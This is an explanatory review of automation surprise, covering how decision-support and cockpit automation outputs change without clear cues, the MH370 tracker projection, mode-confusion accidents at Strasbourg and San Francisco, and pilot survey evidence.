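# Automation surprise in decision-support systems whose outputs change without clear cues

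## What automation surprise is and how an output comes to change

Automation surprise occurs when a person finds that an automated system is behaving differently than expected. The term comes from aviation research in the 1990s, when airline cockpits had many computers that could change how they flew the aircraft without a new command from the crew. It also occurs with decision-support systems, such as hospital sepsis alarms and sales forecasts, which gather information, analyse it or make recommendations but leave the decision and the action to a person. In these systems, the surprise is a change in an output, such as a warning or a number, that the user did not expect or cannot explain.

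In a hypothetical case, an air traffic controller is watching two airliners at the same altitude on crossing routes. Her conflict-detection tool, which predicts minutes ahead which aircraft will come too close to each other, lists the pair as eight minutes from a conflict, with less than 5 nautical miles between them at the closest point. She starts to work out a turn for one of them, but the warning disappears. Neither pilot has spoken and neither aircraft has visibly turned, so she drops the plan and moves on to another part of her sector. Then the warning comes back. She can see that the output changed, but she has no cue to tell her whether something changed in the sky or only in the tool. She also has less time to act than when the warning first appeared.

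### The gap comes first, the surprise later

Automation surprise occurs when automation behaves differently from what the operator expects, according to a representative definition by Palmer (1995), quoted in *Safety Assessment 2030* (Meyer, Bjursten Carlsson and colleagues, 2024), a project report from Sweden's air navigation provider LFV. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) uses the term for situations in which an action of the automatic flight system, or the lack of one, surprises the crew, citing the handbook chapter *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997). The lack of an action matters a good deal for advisory tools, because a missing warning can violate an expectation just as a false one can.

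Palmer's wording, taken literally, covers a mismatch that nobody has noticed, which is an odd thing to call a surprise. Woods and Sarter's account, which rests on simulator studies, surveys and incident reports, treats the mismatch and the surprise as separate events. The mismatch comes first, when what the crew believe the automation is set up to do differs from what it is actually doing. It can be caused by a wrong input or by an indirect mode change, in which the system changes its own behaviour based on its internal logic and sensor readings. (A mode is a state of the system that determines how it treats a given input or situation.) The surprise comes later, when the crew discover the mismatch. Woods and Sarter found that crews seldom discover it from the displays. Instead, they notice that the aircraft has flown past the point where it should have begun to descend, or through the altitude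 where it should have levelled off, and by then there may be little time left to recover.

Meyer and colleagues proposed the term "discrepancy of expectation" for the gap between what the user expects and what the automation does, whether or not the user has noticed it. They found that focusing on the operator's expectation made it easier to explain why it goes wrong. The term "surprise" is still useful for the moment when the user notices the discrepancy. Surprise is unpleasant, but it may well be better than an unnoticed discrepancy, because recovery can start only once the user notices the gap. Until then, the user keeps acting on a false belief.

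Not every silent discrepancy is dangerous. Woods and Sarter report that in everyday operations these breakdowns mostly pass without significant consequences, because skilled people catch or work around them. With advisory tools, however, people lack the usual way of catching them. A pilot who misunderstands the autopilot will eventually see the aircraft do something strange. But when a conflict detector stops checking a pair of aircraft, the controller sees a blank space on the screen, just as they would if the sector were quiet.

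All of this can happen without a fault. Woods and Sarter collected designers' replies to evidence of such breakdowns. One reply was "performed as designed," which can be true. In the invented case, the software may have computed all three outputs correctly.

### When surprises are likely

According to Woods and Sarter, the potential for surprise is greatest when three conditions occur together. The automated system acts without an immediately preceding instruction from its user, the user's mental model (the understanding used to predict what the system will do next) has gaps, and the system gives little feedback about what it is doing or is about to do.

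These conditions come from cockpits, where the automation operates the controls. Woods and Sarter saw the same patterns in studies of physicians using computer-based systems in critical care, which is some reason to think that they are not peculiar to flying. Nearly all advisory tools, however, revise their output without an instruction from the user. For example, a conflict detector recalculates whenever new radar data arrive, and a forecast refreshes overnight. Acting without an instruction therefore doesn't distinguish risky tools from safe ones, and the risk depends on the gaps in the user's model and on the feedback.

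Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, names the same two main causes, inadequate mental models and inadequate information about the state of the automation. He concludes that surprises with different causes need different remedies. If the controller does not know that her tool ignores aircraft below a certain altitude, someone can teach her, but more teaching will do very little if she knows this and cannot see today's altitude setting. Norman (1989) had already blamed "inappropriate feedback and interaction" rather than "overautomation" in the subtitle of *The "Problem" of Automation*.

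Woods and Sarter call it the escalation principle when people have to handle more information as trouble in the underlying process grows or events speed up. Any work the interface adds therefore piles up when the user is least able to handle it. A vanishing warning about two aircraft merely puzzles the controller on a quiet night, but at the morning peak, when she has twenty aircraft to watch, it takes attention she needs for the other eighteen.

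### Startle, situation awareness and the stages of automation

Startle and surprise are different reactions. Startle is a reflex, the body's jump at a bang or a sudden siren, and it can occur even when the person knew the noise was coming. Surprise is a response to a mismatch with what one believed, and it can be entirely quiet. *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) presents a conceptual model of how the two interact. In this model, pilots perceive and act through "frames", which are learned knowledge structures. An unexpected event requires them to reframe, either by adapting the frame or by replacing it with one that fits. Landman and colleagues attribute many failures in unexpected situations to insufficient reframing, and they argue that startle and acute stress make reframing harder. The paper synthesizes the literature and uses accidents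 as illustrations, so it offers plausible explanations of cases but does not measure how large each effect is.

For advisory tools, the reframing half of the model is usually the relevant one. A line dropping out of a list isn't startling, but the controller still has to replace the frame "these two will pass too close" with another, and perhaps return to it half a minute later. An advisory tool that sounds a loud alarm can startle the controller and require reframing at the same time.

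Situation awareness is the user's grasp of what is going on: noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next. When the user works with automation, those facts include the automation's state. According to 2016 work by Endsley, cited by Meyer and colleagues, a major factor in automation-related errors is that operators lose track of that state. They then detect problems slowly and need extra time to understand the settings. A controller can therefore understand the traffic very well but not her tool, and when the warning vanishes, she may wrongly conclude that the traffic has changed.

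It also matters which stages of the work are automated. Meyer and colleagues use the four stages that Parasuraman published in 2000: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. A system can be highly automated at one stage and hardly at all at another. In the invented case, radar processing acquires the positions and the conflict detector analyses them. A more automated version would also propose a turn, which is decision selection. The controller speaks to the pilot herself, so implementation stays manual, as it does by definition with every decision-support system.

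Meyer and colleagues argue that automation surprise can also arise with tools that only gather or display information. Researchers had assumed it was limited to the later stages, where machines choose and act, and had often considered air traffic control unaffected. But controllers base their decisions on the information these tools provide, and pilots rely on what controllers tell them. A wrong position at the acquisition stage also leads to a wrong prediction at the analysis stage and, if the tool makes recommendations, a wrong recommendation, even though the tool computes each correctly from its input.

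### Six reasons why an output changes

A user who sees an output change tends to read it as news about the world. Often it is. To see what else it could be, write the output *y* as a function of everything that feeds into it:

*y* = *f*(*x*, *m*, *v*, *h*, *r*)

Here *x* stands for the data about the case, *m* for the mode, *v* for the version of the rules, thresholds and model, *h* for what the tool has stored about this user, and *r* for a random draw, if the tool makes one. The output can change only if at least one of these has changed. There are six possible causes rather than five because the data can change in two ways. A real observation may replace an older one, or a projection may fill in for a missing one.

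| What changed | What the user sees | What he or she is likely to infer wrongly | Check that identifies the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | A whole class of cases gets different treatment at the same moment | The danger has passed, or has just arisen | Read the mode and the time of its last change; set it back and see whether the old output returns |
| New data | The estimate for one case moves while others stay put | The tool is unreliable, or something dramatic has happened to that case | Compare the stored inputs before and after; feed the old ones back in |
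| Missing or stale data, replaced by a projection | An output that continues smoothly, then jumps when real data return | The tool is observing the real thing | Look up the age and origin of the last real observation |
| New rule, threshold or model version | Familiar kinds of case come out differently from a certain date, for everyone | The world has changed, or memory is at fault | Run the same stored cases through the old and the new version |
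| Random variation between runs | Different answers to an identical request | The tool has found something new | Repeat the identical request several times with all else fixed |
| Adaptation to the user | Outputs drift over weeks; a colleague gets a different output for the same case | Fewer warnings mean fewer dangers; colleagues see the same thing | Run the case under a colleague's profile or an empty one |

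New data are a legitimate reason for an output to change, but they can still produce the flicker in the invented case. At 480 knots an airliner covers 64 nautical miles in eight minutes. If the tool extends the current track in a straight line, an error of one degree in the measured direction of flight moves the predicted position sideways by 64 × tan 1°, or about 1.1 nautical miles. An error of half a degree moves it by just over half a mile. Suppose that the true closest distance will be 5.0 miles and the tool warns below 5. Successive radar updates, each a fraction of a degree off, could then give predictions of 4.7, 5.3 and 4.8 miles, so the warning would appear, disappear and return. The estimate barely changes, but it crosses the threshold each time, and the controller sees only whether there is a warning.

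A mode change looks different because it affects many cases at once. If the neighbouring desk has set a filter that hides aircraft outside a certain altitude band, several warnings disappear together. The user can notice this pattern if enough warnings were on the screen. If only one was listed, the user cannot tell by looking whether a filter hid it or the conflict was resolved. In cockpits, the classic source of surprise has been mode confusion, a false belief about which mode is active or what it does.

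A new threshold or model version resembles a mode change that the user cannot undo. If someone raises the warning distance from 5 to 6 miles overnight, the next morning the system treats every pair of aircraft predicted to pass between 5 and 6 miles apart as a conflict. The controller's mental model, which was correct the day before, is now wrong through no lapse of her own. Users of online AI services may have a harder time, because the supplier can change the model without changing its name.

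Random variation is rare in a conventional conflict detector, which gives the same output for the same input. Many language models, however, generate text partly at random, so the same question asked twice can get two different answers. The likely mistake is to treat the second answer as a correction of the first, although both are based on the same information.

Adaptation is the slowest cause and perhaps the hardest to catch. For example, if a controller dismisses warnings about a certain pair of routes for a month, a filter that learns from dismissals may rank those warnings lower and lower until they drop off the visible part of the list. She likes having a shorter list but never sees it change.

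An assessor can identify why an output changed by varying one factor at a time. This requires a record of every factor just before and just after the change. The assessor can start by repeating the identical run, because a single comparison can't identify the cause if the tool's output varies by itself. The next step is to restore the old data, mode, version and user profile, each on its own, to see which one brings back the old output.

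Sometimes no single change explains the new output. Suppose fresh data lower the predicted distance between two aircraft from 5.6 to 5.2 miles in the same hour that an update raises the warning threshold from 5.0 to 5.5. Neither change alone would trigger a warning, because 5.2 is above the old threshold and 5.6 is above the new one. Together they do, so it would be arbitrary to blame only one of them.

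A controller who has eight minutes can do hardly any of this. She can read a mode indicator or the age of the data, if the screen shows them. Developers and safety assessors can replay runs afterwards, but only if somebody has kept the records.

### A projection taken for a position: the search for MH370

With stale data, the danger is that an output does not change when it should. On 8 March 2014, Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 left Kuala Lumpur for Beijing with 239 people on board and disappeared. Meyer and colleagues use what followed as their example of automation surprise in air traffic control. The example involves Flight Explorer, the program that staff in the airline's operations centre used to follow its fleet.

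The *Safety Investigation Report* (2018) by the Malaysian ICAO Annex 13 Safety Investigation Team for MH370 is the official account. The airline's program estimated an aircraft's position from its flight plan and, for a Boeing 777, corrected the estimate every 30 minutes with data downloaded from the aircraft. The last download from MH370 arrived at 01:07 local time. The pilots made their last radio call at 01:19, and about a minute later the transponder signal disappeared from the controllers' radar. The aircraft turned back across the Malay Peninsula. The download due at 01:37 never came, but the airline's screen kept showing the flight moving along its planned track.

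At 01:39 controllers in Ho Chi Minh City, who should have taken over flight MH370, asked controllers in Kuala Lumpur where it was. The Kuala Lumpur controllers asked the airline, and shortly after 02:03 they passed on its reply that the aircraft was in Cambodian airspace. By 02:15 the airline was telling the watch supervisor that it could exchange signals with the flight. Around 02:35 it supplied coordinates off Vietnam, and the Malaysian transport ministry's timeline, *Actions Taken Between 01:38 and 06:14 on Saturday 8 March*, records the message as "normal condition based on signal download". The Kuala Lumpur controllers then told Ho Chi Minh City that MH370 was still flying and sending position reports. The airline's operations centre did not explain until 03:30 that its tracker showed a projection and could not be relied on for the aircraft's real position. The airline repeated this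 in a public statement published by The Star (2014).

The member of staff on duty told investigators that he "did not notice that the position was actually projected movement and not actual". He could not explain the system clearly, which he blamed on a lack of training, and the office had no user manual when the team asked for it. His mental model of the system therefore had gaps. Feedback also seems to have been weak, since a projected position evidently looked enough like a reported one for him to miss the difference. He did tell the team that the program projected positions between updates, but because he was interviewed afterwards, it is unclear how much of this he had in mind that night.

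The mistake was also easy to learn, because on ordinary flights the projected and actual positions match, and nothing contradicts the belief that the screen shows real positions. The word "Cambodia" came from a misreading too, since the planned route did not cross that country. According to the airline's statement, as Astro Awani reported it, the name appeared on the map when staff zoomed in, and they deduced the location from it.

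Meyer and colleagues' account needs correcting in places against the official report. They write that the transponder was deliberately deactivated, but the Safety Investigation Team for MH370 could not establish why the signal ceased. The team thought it more likely that someone had switched systems off or that their power had failed than that the systems had malfunctioned. Meyer and colleagues also say that both control centres relied on the false position until 03:30, over two hours after the transponder signal was lost. But Kuala Lumpur had the airline's information for about an hour and a half of that time, and Ho Chi Minh City kept questioning it. At 02:07 its controllers pointed out that Phnom Penh knew nothing of the flight, and at 02:18 they confirmed that the planned route ran only through Vietnamese airspace.

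The report supports treating the projection as a contributing cause of the delay, but it does not support a stronger claim. The rescue coordination centre started work at 05:30, two hours after the correction. The investigators criticised controllers at both centres for not declaring the emergency phases when they should have, and judged that the tracker's information had "further complicated the situation".

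The check listed in the table, the age of the last real observation, would have exposed the error. At 02:15, when the watch supervisor heard that the airline was exchanging signals with the flight, the newest download was 67 minutes old and two half-hourly reports had failed to arrive. Kuala Lumpur's radar recording contained a similar cue. After a replay, the supervisor noted that the aircraft's label had begun "coasting" 4 to 5 miles past the handover point, which means that the radar returns had stopped and the system was predicting the track. The investigators found no evidence that the controllers had watched the radar display continuously.

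Accounts of such events differ on where to look for the cause. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, contrasts a model that judges an individual's thinking against a norm with one in which people and machines make sense of a situation jointly. The first model can explain the MH370 case as an undertrained man misreading a screen. But the controllers who acted on the position never saw that screen. They heard about it by telephone, and the claim became stronger with each retelling, from an aircraft displayed on a map to signals exchanged and finally to position reports received. A timestamp on the airline's display would have helped the controllers only if somebody had read it out to them.

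## How pilots miss or misread changes in cockpit automation

Airline pilots miss many mode changes in their automation and misunderstand others. This happens even though, unlike the controllers in the MH370 case, they can see the automation's displays themselves. The displays show which modes are active, and pilots are trained in what the modes do.

### How the mode changes

An airliner's flight management system plans the route and can fly it through the autopilot and automatic throttles. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe the Boeing 737-300's version, which pilots instruct in two places. Pilots can enter a whole route on a keyboard unit, with the altitudes and speeds to meet along it, and the lateral and vertical navigation modes then follow it without further input. They can also dial in a single target, such as a heading or an altitude,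 on a separate control panel and select a mode that captures and holds it.

A mode can change because a pilot selects another one, because the aircraft reaches a target, or because the system is protecting the aircraft. When the aircraft reaches a new altitude, for example, the system switches from a climb mode to one that holds that altitude. If a pilot selects a climb so steep that the airspeed leaves its target range, the system switches from the mode that holds the chosen rate of climb to one that keeps the speed safe. The rate of climb may then change sharply although nobody has touched the controls.

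The cue to a mode change is a few letters on the main flight display. A typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, lateral and vertical control, according to Boeing researchers quoted in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008). When a mode changes, a green box briefly surrounds its name. Pilots have a reason to look for the box after pressing a button, but not after a change that nobody requested.

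Ordinary events can change an autopilot's mode without the pilots noticing, according to pilots' reports to the US incident reporting system, which Rosenkrans also quotes. In February 2007, a first officer on a DC-9 cruising at 34,000 feet knocked the autopilot out of the mode that held the altitude and into a climb mode while cleaning the throttles and autopilot panel with a wet wipe. Light turbulence masked the slow climb until an altitude alert went off at 34,250 feet. That December, turbulence from the aircraft ahead put a Boeing 737 into a different roll mode during a turn. Neither pilot noticed that the autopilot was no longer turning to the assigned heading, and they were about 70 degrees off course when a controller told them.

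A pilot who knows which mode is active may still not know which target the automation is using, because a setting in one place can override a setting in another. One crew in Sarter and Woods's survey had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control stopped their climb at 29,000, and they didn't change the cruise altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots while they worked out why. They then started the descent themselves. The aircraft was now well above the computer's planned path, so the computer made it descend at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the path, and the controllers' system raised an alert. The computer had worked as programmed throughout, but its settings had not matched the crew's expectations since the level-off, well before they noticed a problem.

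### What pilots know about the modes

Sarter and Woods sent their questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. Two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. These shares may well be too high, because only 15 per cent of the pilots replied and those with a surprise to describe had more reason to do so. The descriptions are more useful than the percentages. Thirty-eight reports concerned the logic of vertical navigation, whose calculated path the pilots could not picture, and 28 concerned mode changes they had not commanded. A larger group of 54 reports arose because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software, so one aircraft would reject an entry that another accepted, often during a busy approach.

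Sarter then watched ten crews in 15 simulator sessions as they learned to fly the aircraft. The crews learned the routine tasks quickly. But even in the last sessions, a pilot who could describe what the automatic throttles did in a normal take-off might struggle to apply that knowledge to an aborted one.

An experiment tested this more systematically. Twenty pilots, 14 of them with experience on the aircraft and six about to finish their training, each flew a simulated hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Sarter and Woods had built in events that would expose the gaps they had already found. On each of the routine tasks, such as changing the route, fewer than six pilots had any difficulty. The less routine questions went much worse:

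- Asked how they would abort a take-off at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 described a procedure that left the automatic throttles connected. Below 64 knots the throttles would have advanced again to take-off power after the pilot pulled them back.
- Only five could name both mode indications they should see during the take-off roll, and three could name neither.
- Only three knew all the ways to leave the approach mode once it had captured the guidance signals to the runway. Seven knew none, and another seven offered at least one method that would not have worked.

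The second result is directly relevant to automation surprise because a pilot who does not know which indication should appear is unlikely to notice that it is missing. Experienced pilots and trainees differed substantially on only three tasks in the scenario, although the trainees were far more likely to enter a new target and forget to activate the mode needed to reach it.

Many of these results come from asking pilots about hypothetical events, so the experiment is better evidence of what pilots understand than of what they would do. In the debriefing, some pilots argued that in a real aborted take-off they could have held the throttles back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who does not expect the throttles to move has no reason to hold them.

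Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, put a related question to a larger group. They described events in which properly working automation had surprised a crew, and asked airline pilots to explain them. They could use the answers of 178 pilots, each of whom saw three of the five events. When an aircraft overshot the radio beam it was meant to follow to the runway, 83 per cent gave only acceptable explanations. For an aircraft that ignored a turn command just after take-off the figure was 48 per cent, and for one that climbed past a newly set altitude 49 per cent. It fell to 29 per cent when an aircraft failed to follow a late change of runway and to 21 per cent when it missed altitude restrictions during a programmed descent. (The paper's abstract gives the range as 19 to 86 per cent, but in its results table those are numbers of pilots.)

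Mauro and colleagues explain the order of difficulty by the kind of knowledge each event requires. A pilot flying by hand can overshoot the beam for the same reasons. The turn and the altitude cases depend on rules with no equivalent in manual flight. The two hardest cases depend on stored data and calculations that the crew cannot easily see. There are only five events, and they differ in other ways, but the explanation fits the earlier complaints about vertical navigation. Neither flight hours nor years of flying predicted who explained the events well. Pilots who rated the flight management system as more predictable did better. Understanding the system may make it more predictable, or pilots who are interested in it may be more likely both to understand it and to find it predictable.

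### Whether they notice the change

Knowledge can help only if the pilot notices the change or thinks to look for it. Rosenkrans describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers induced vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display showed each change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots deviated significantly from the intended flight path.

Another estimate is that pilots fail to detect 30 to 40 per cent of mode changes despite the green box. Rosenkrans takes this figure from a 2004 conference paper by Boorman and Mumaw of Boeing, which attributes it to "Boeing research". The quoted passage does not say how many pilots took part, what they were doing, or what counted as detecting a change. The definition of detection could affect the figure considerably, because a pilot who expected the aircraft to level off, and saw it do so, may never have looked at the new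 label and may not have needed to. Until someone traces the figure to a particular experiment, it is best to treat it as a manufacturer's estimate of how often pilots miss mode changes, not of how often those changes surprise them.

In a 2007 eye-tracking study, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens had 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a one-hour scenario in a full simulator. The pilots looked at basic readings such as speed and altitude much more than at the indications of how they had set up the automation. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed automatic changes. In other cases they looked at the mode label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft's behaviour. Mumaw and Billman draw on the study in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* to argue that looking at an indication does not ensure awareness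 or understanding. They add that a person can be aware of something without looking at it, so eye tracking alone cannot prove that a pilot missed a change.

Pilots reasonably prioritize speed and altitude over the mode label, because these readings show whether the aircraft is safe now and, on most flights, that the automation is doing what it should. The mode label is most useful when it indicates something about the next minute that the current readings do not.

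A pilot who notices that something is wrong may still not find the cause. In a 2015 simulator study, Dehais and colleagues created a conflict between the pilots and the autopilot. The pilots searched the displays a great deal but took in little of the information that would have explained the conflict. A user in this state has already been surprised but still has the wrong mental model, and more searching uses up time without correcting it.

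A second pilot may not catch what the first one misses. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews and described "parallel monitoring" by the two pilots. If both look at the same instruments at the same time, they are likely to overlook the same label, so they provide less protection than two independent checks would.

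### Strasbourg and San Francisco

The crash of an Airbus A320 on its approach to Strasbourg in January 1992 shows how a crew can read the displays and still be wrong. The investigators, whom Rosenkrans quotes second-hand, concluded that the crew had unintentionally commanded the abnormally high rate of descent because they believed a different vertical mode was active.

On that aircraft, pilots used one knob to set a descent either as an angle or as a rate, depending on the mode, so "33" could mean 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet per minute. In the usual reconstruction, the crew wanted the angle and got the rate. At a ground speed of, say, 145 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 850 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended nearly four times as fast as they intended.

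The impact came about 47 seconds after the descent began. At a steady 3,300 feet per minute, an aircraft loses almost 2,600 feet in that time, compared with roughly 660 feet at the intended angle. The crew could have glanced at the selected figure and been reassured, because it showed the digits they wanted. The mode label, the format of the number and the rate of descent all contradicted that impression. The captain may have been flying mainly by a head-up display that did not show the mode, and the aircraft had no ground proximity warning system.

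Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, approached San Francisco in clear weather in July 2013. The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the loss of automatic speed control to a short series of actions. The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying selected a mode meant to bring it down. But the altitude set on the panel was above the aircraft, and the automation began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This combination put the automatic throttle into HOLD, a mode in which it left the levers where they were and no longer controlled the speed.

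The aviation news site Avi-Go notes in *Automation Surprise* that the crew still expected the automatic throttle to maintain a safe airspeed. With the engines at idle, the aircraft slowed, sank below its path and struck the seawall in front of the runway. The pilot had made every input himself, but their combination caused a critical change he had not asked for. The display did show HOLD. Twenty years earlier, when Sarter and Woods asked 20 pilots which mode indications they would see during take-off, only eight mentioned the corresponding throttle-hold indication on the 737.

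At Strasbourg, the crew seem to have misinterpreted a number because they had the wrong mode in mind. At San Francisco, an indirect mode change removed a protection the crew relied on. Both accidents also had other causes, including how the crews managed and monitored the approach. These two accidents cannot show how often either error occurs.

### What 200 Dutch pilots reported

The best evidence on how often pilots experience automation surprises is a survey of routine flying. In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each experiences about three surprises a year, or roughly one in every 110 flights at the sample's median of 28 flights a month. Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, in more complex modes and during duty periods of over eight hours.

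The automation surprises were rarely serious. In 90 per cent of cases the aircraft never entered an undesired state, and only one case led to damage. De Boer and Hurts estimate that a pilot has a surprise worth reporting to the authorities once every one to three years. Some surprises lasted only a moment. One pilot said that the aircraft can turn back towards the start of an approach when the crew reprogram it, and that although the reason is clear, "a fraction of a second you are still surprised".

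De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the same answers to decide between two explanations. In their 2010 model, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute surprises to complacency. When automation works well day after day, people trust it too much, check it less, and lose track of what it is doing. Their complacency grows as long as nothing contradicts that trust, but a single failure can reduce trust considerably. Parasuraman and Manzey judge a person's monitoring against an ideal way of dividing attention and want to make users more resistant to complacency.

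Rankin, Woltjer and Field published a sensemaking model in 2016 in which a pilot continually fits observations into a frame, a term they use in much the same sense as Landman and colleagues. In this model, a surprise is the moment when the observations no longer fit. This happens mainly because the pilot doesn't know how the automation behaves in the present situation. Rankin and colleagues recommend training with ambiguous and conflicting information.

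De Boer and Dekker derived three tests from these differences. If the complacency model is right, trust should fall after a surprise, an alert or a colleague should often reveal the problem, and pilots should name excessive trust and poor situation awareness as causes. The answers seemed to favour sensemaking on all three. Of 180 pilots who described a surprise, 106 (59 per cent) said that their trust had not changed, and only 17 reported a reduction in the upper half of the six-point scale. Of the 176 who said how the surprise came to light, 89 per cent had noticed it themselves, 7 per cent had learned of it from an alerting system, 5 per cent from a colleague and none from air traffic control. Relatively few pilots named excessive trust or poor situation awareness as causes.

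The second test has a serious flaw, because a survey of remembered surprises leaves out every discrepancy that nobody noticed. Suppose that the automation departs from a pilot's expectations ten times a year and the pilot notices three. The survey records three surprises, nearly all of them self-discovered, just as it would if only three had occurred. The wording narrowed the selection further, because pilots had to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and a pilot who exclaims this has usually noticed something already. Pilots do miss discrepancies, as the 737 crew did when a controller had to tell them about their heading. If complacency plays a role, it should produce this kind of unnoticed discrepancy.

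The trust result is also weaker than it looks. As De Boer and Dekker quote them, Parasuraman and Manzey claim that one contradiction *may* reduce trust considerably, which is compatible with no change in many pilots. De Boer and Dekker's test showing that the answers were not random (χ² = 252 with 5 degrees of freedom) only compares them with an even spread of 30 pilots at each of the six points. The statistic would be identical if the counts were reversed, with 106 pilots reporting much less trust. Their test of who discovered the surprise has the same limitation, so the two tests show that the answers cluster but don't compare the two models.

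Pilots could name several causes, and in 63 per cent of the events they named a system malfunction. De Boer and Dekker count this as a lack of understanding because, they argue, aircraft systems very rarely break. They are probably right about many cases. Mauro and colleagues also write that these systems rarely malfunction, although pilots complain that they misbehave. But the questionnaire offered lack of knowledge as a separate answer, and De Boer and Dekker had no maintenance records to show which systems had worked. The most common answer also can't test a model if that model is the reason for reading the answer as support.

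The percentages also mix two denominators. The pilots gave 315 reasons for 180 events. The 63 per cent for malfunctions must be a share of events, because 63 per cent of 315 would be 198 mentions, more than there were events. The figures for excessive trust and situation awareness, 12 and 8 per cent, are shares of the 315 reasons. The caption to the paper's chart of causes notes that the total exceeds 100 per cent, as it would if the chart showed shares of events. Putting everything on that basis changes the comparison:

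| Cause of the latest surprise | Percentage in the text | Mentions | Share of the 180 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| System malfunction | 63% | about 113 | 63% |
| Wrong manual input | 24% | about 43 | 24% |
| Lack of knowledge of aircraft systems | 19% | about 34 | 19% |
| Too much trust or complacency | 12% | 38 | 21% |
| Lack of situation awareness | 8% | 25 | 14% |

The numbers of mentions in the first three rows were calculated from the percentages, assuming that all three are percentages of events. This is very likely but not certain for manual input and knowledge. If those two were percentages of reasons instead, the five causes in the table would account for about 310 of the 315 reasons, leaving almost none for the questionnaire's other options. If all three are percentages of events, the pilots blamed excessive trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge, the opposite of what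 the published figures suggest.

When asked separately how often each cause contributes to surprises in general, pilots did rate lack of knowledge slightly higher (an average of 3.1 on a six-point scale) than excessive trust (2.9) or lack of situation awareness (2.6). These ratings are opinions, and people may find it easier to admit to not knowing something than to not paying attention. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge the limits of self-reports and consider it possible, though "slightly far-fetched", that pilots prefer to remember surprises they resolved themselves.

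The survey is good evidence about the surprises that pilots notice and remember, but it does not refute the complacency model. The two models may not compete as directly as De Boer and Dekker suppose. Complacency could explain why a pilot fails to check the mode before anything seems wrong, and sensemaking could explain what happens once the aircraft does something odd. The eye-tracking results fit the complacency explanation, and the difficulty of explaining programmed descents fits the sensemaking one. Training pilots only to check more often would leave the gaps in their knowledge of the automation's logic, and pilots taught only that logic could explain a change but might not look for it.

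### Later surveys and incident reports

Later evidence on frequency is broadly similar. In a survey of 145 Brazilian airline pilots, whose main figures Avi-Go also reports, pilots averaged about two mode confusions a year. Vertical navigation was the most troublesome function, and approach and landing was the riskiest phase. As in the Netherlands, less experienced pilots had more mode confusions. Experience seems to reduce the number of surprises, although it did not improve the explanations in Mauro and colleagues' study. Perhaps pilots learn which situations to avoid or watch closely without learning why the automation behaves as it does.

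Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, analysed US incident reports in which pilots said the automation had done something unexpected. Some surprises begin with an alert to an anomaly, others with an unexpected control movement, and others with the automation disconnecting. Because such reports are voluntary, they show what kinds of surprise occur but cannot give a rate per flight. The trade publication AIN (2024) reviewed a more recent set of reports from NASA's reporting system and found that the most common crew errors were the same as in the past. It adds that greater reliance on satellite-based routes and approaches has made these errors worse.

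*Startle and surprise in helicopter operations* (Vlaskamp, Pollitt and colleagues, 2025) is a newer survey with a broader scope. Of 234 helicopter pilots, 96 per cent had experienced a startling or surprising event that affected them, and only 38 per cent had received specific training for such events. The most stressful events included disorientation, tail rotor trouble and unplanned flight into cloud. The survey did not separate out automation modes, so the 96 per cent cannot be compared with the three surprises a year in the Dutch survey.

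### What carries over to tools that only advise

None of these percentages transfers directly to an advisory tool, because they come from trained crews with particular displays, and what a pilot counts as a surprise depends on the aircraft's movement. The share of surprises that users discover for themselves transfers least well. Woods and Sarter found that crews mostly detect a discrepancy from the aircraft's behaviour. Someone who uses a sales forecast or a hospital risk score has no such signal until the outcome is known, perhaps weeks later, and may then attribute a bad result to chance. If an assessor asks these users how often the tool has surprised them, their answers will probably undercount the surprises, quite possibly by more than pilots' answers would.

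The kind of error made at Strasbourg can also happen in systems without an autopilot. A risk score of 12 could mean a 12 per cent chance of deterioration within a day in one mode and within a week in another. A doctor who assumes the wrong period will misjudge the patient's risk despite reading the number correctly, and rereading it won't help. An assessor can find such cases by listing every output that looks the same in two modes and checking whether the right decision depends on the mode.

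Decision-support tools can also make protective mode changes. A tool may switch to a simpler calculation when one of its data feeds fails, so that it can still give an estimate. This is sensible, as it is for an aircraft to give up a steep climb to keep its speed. But the user didn't request the change, and the new estimate can look like the old one. Pilots often miss the mode label even though they are trained to read it, so a small note saying "fallback estimate" seems unlikely to work much better for users without such training. This is an inference from cockpits, and someone at a desk may have more time to read the note. Nobody can tell from pilot studies alone how much difference that makes.

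Mauro and colleagues' results suggest that users of an advisory tool will have most trouble explaining a change when it depends on stored data and hidden calculations. Pilots did badly in such cases, but did well when the automation was solving the same problem as a person flying by hand. Many advisory tools resemble the harder cases, since they combine more inputs than the user sees and have no simple manual equivalent. General job experience may not be enough, so an assessor should test whether experienced users can explain the tool's changes.

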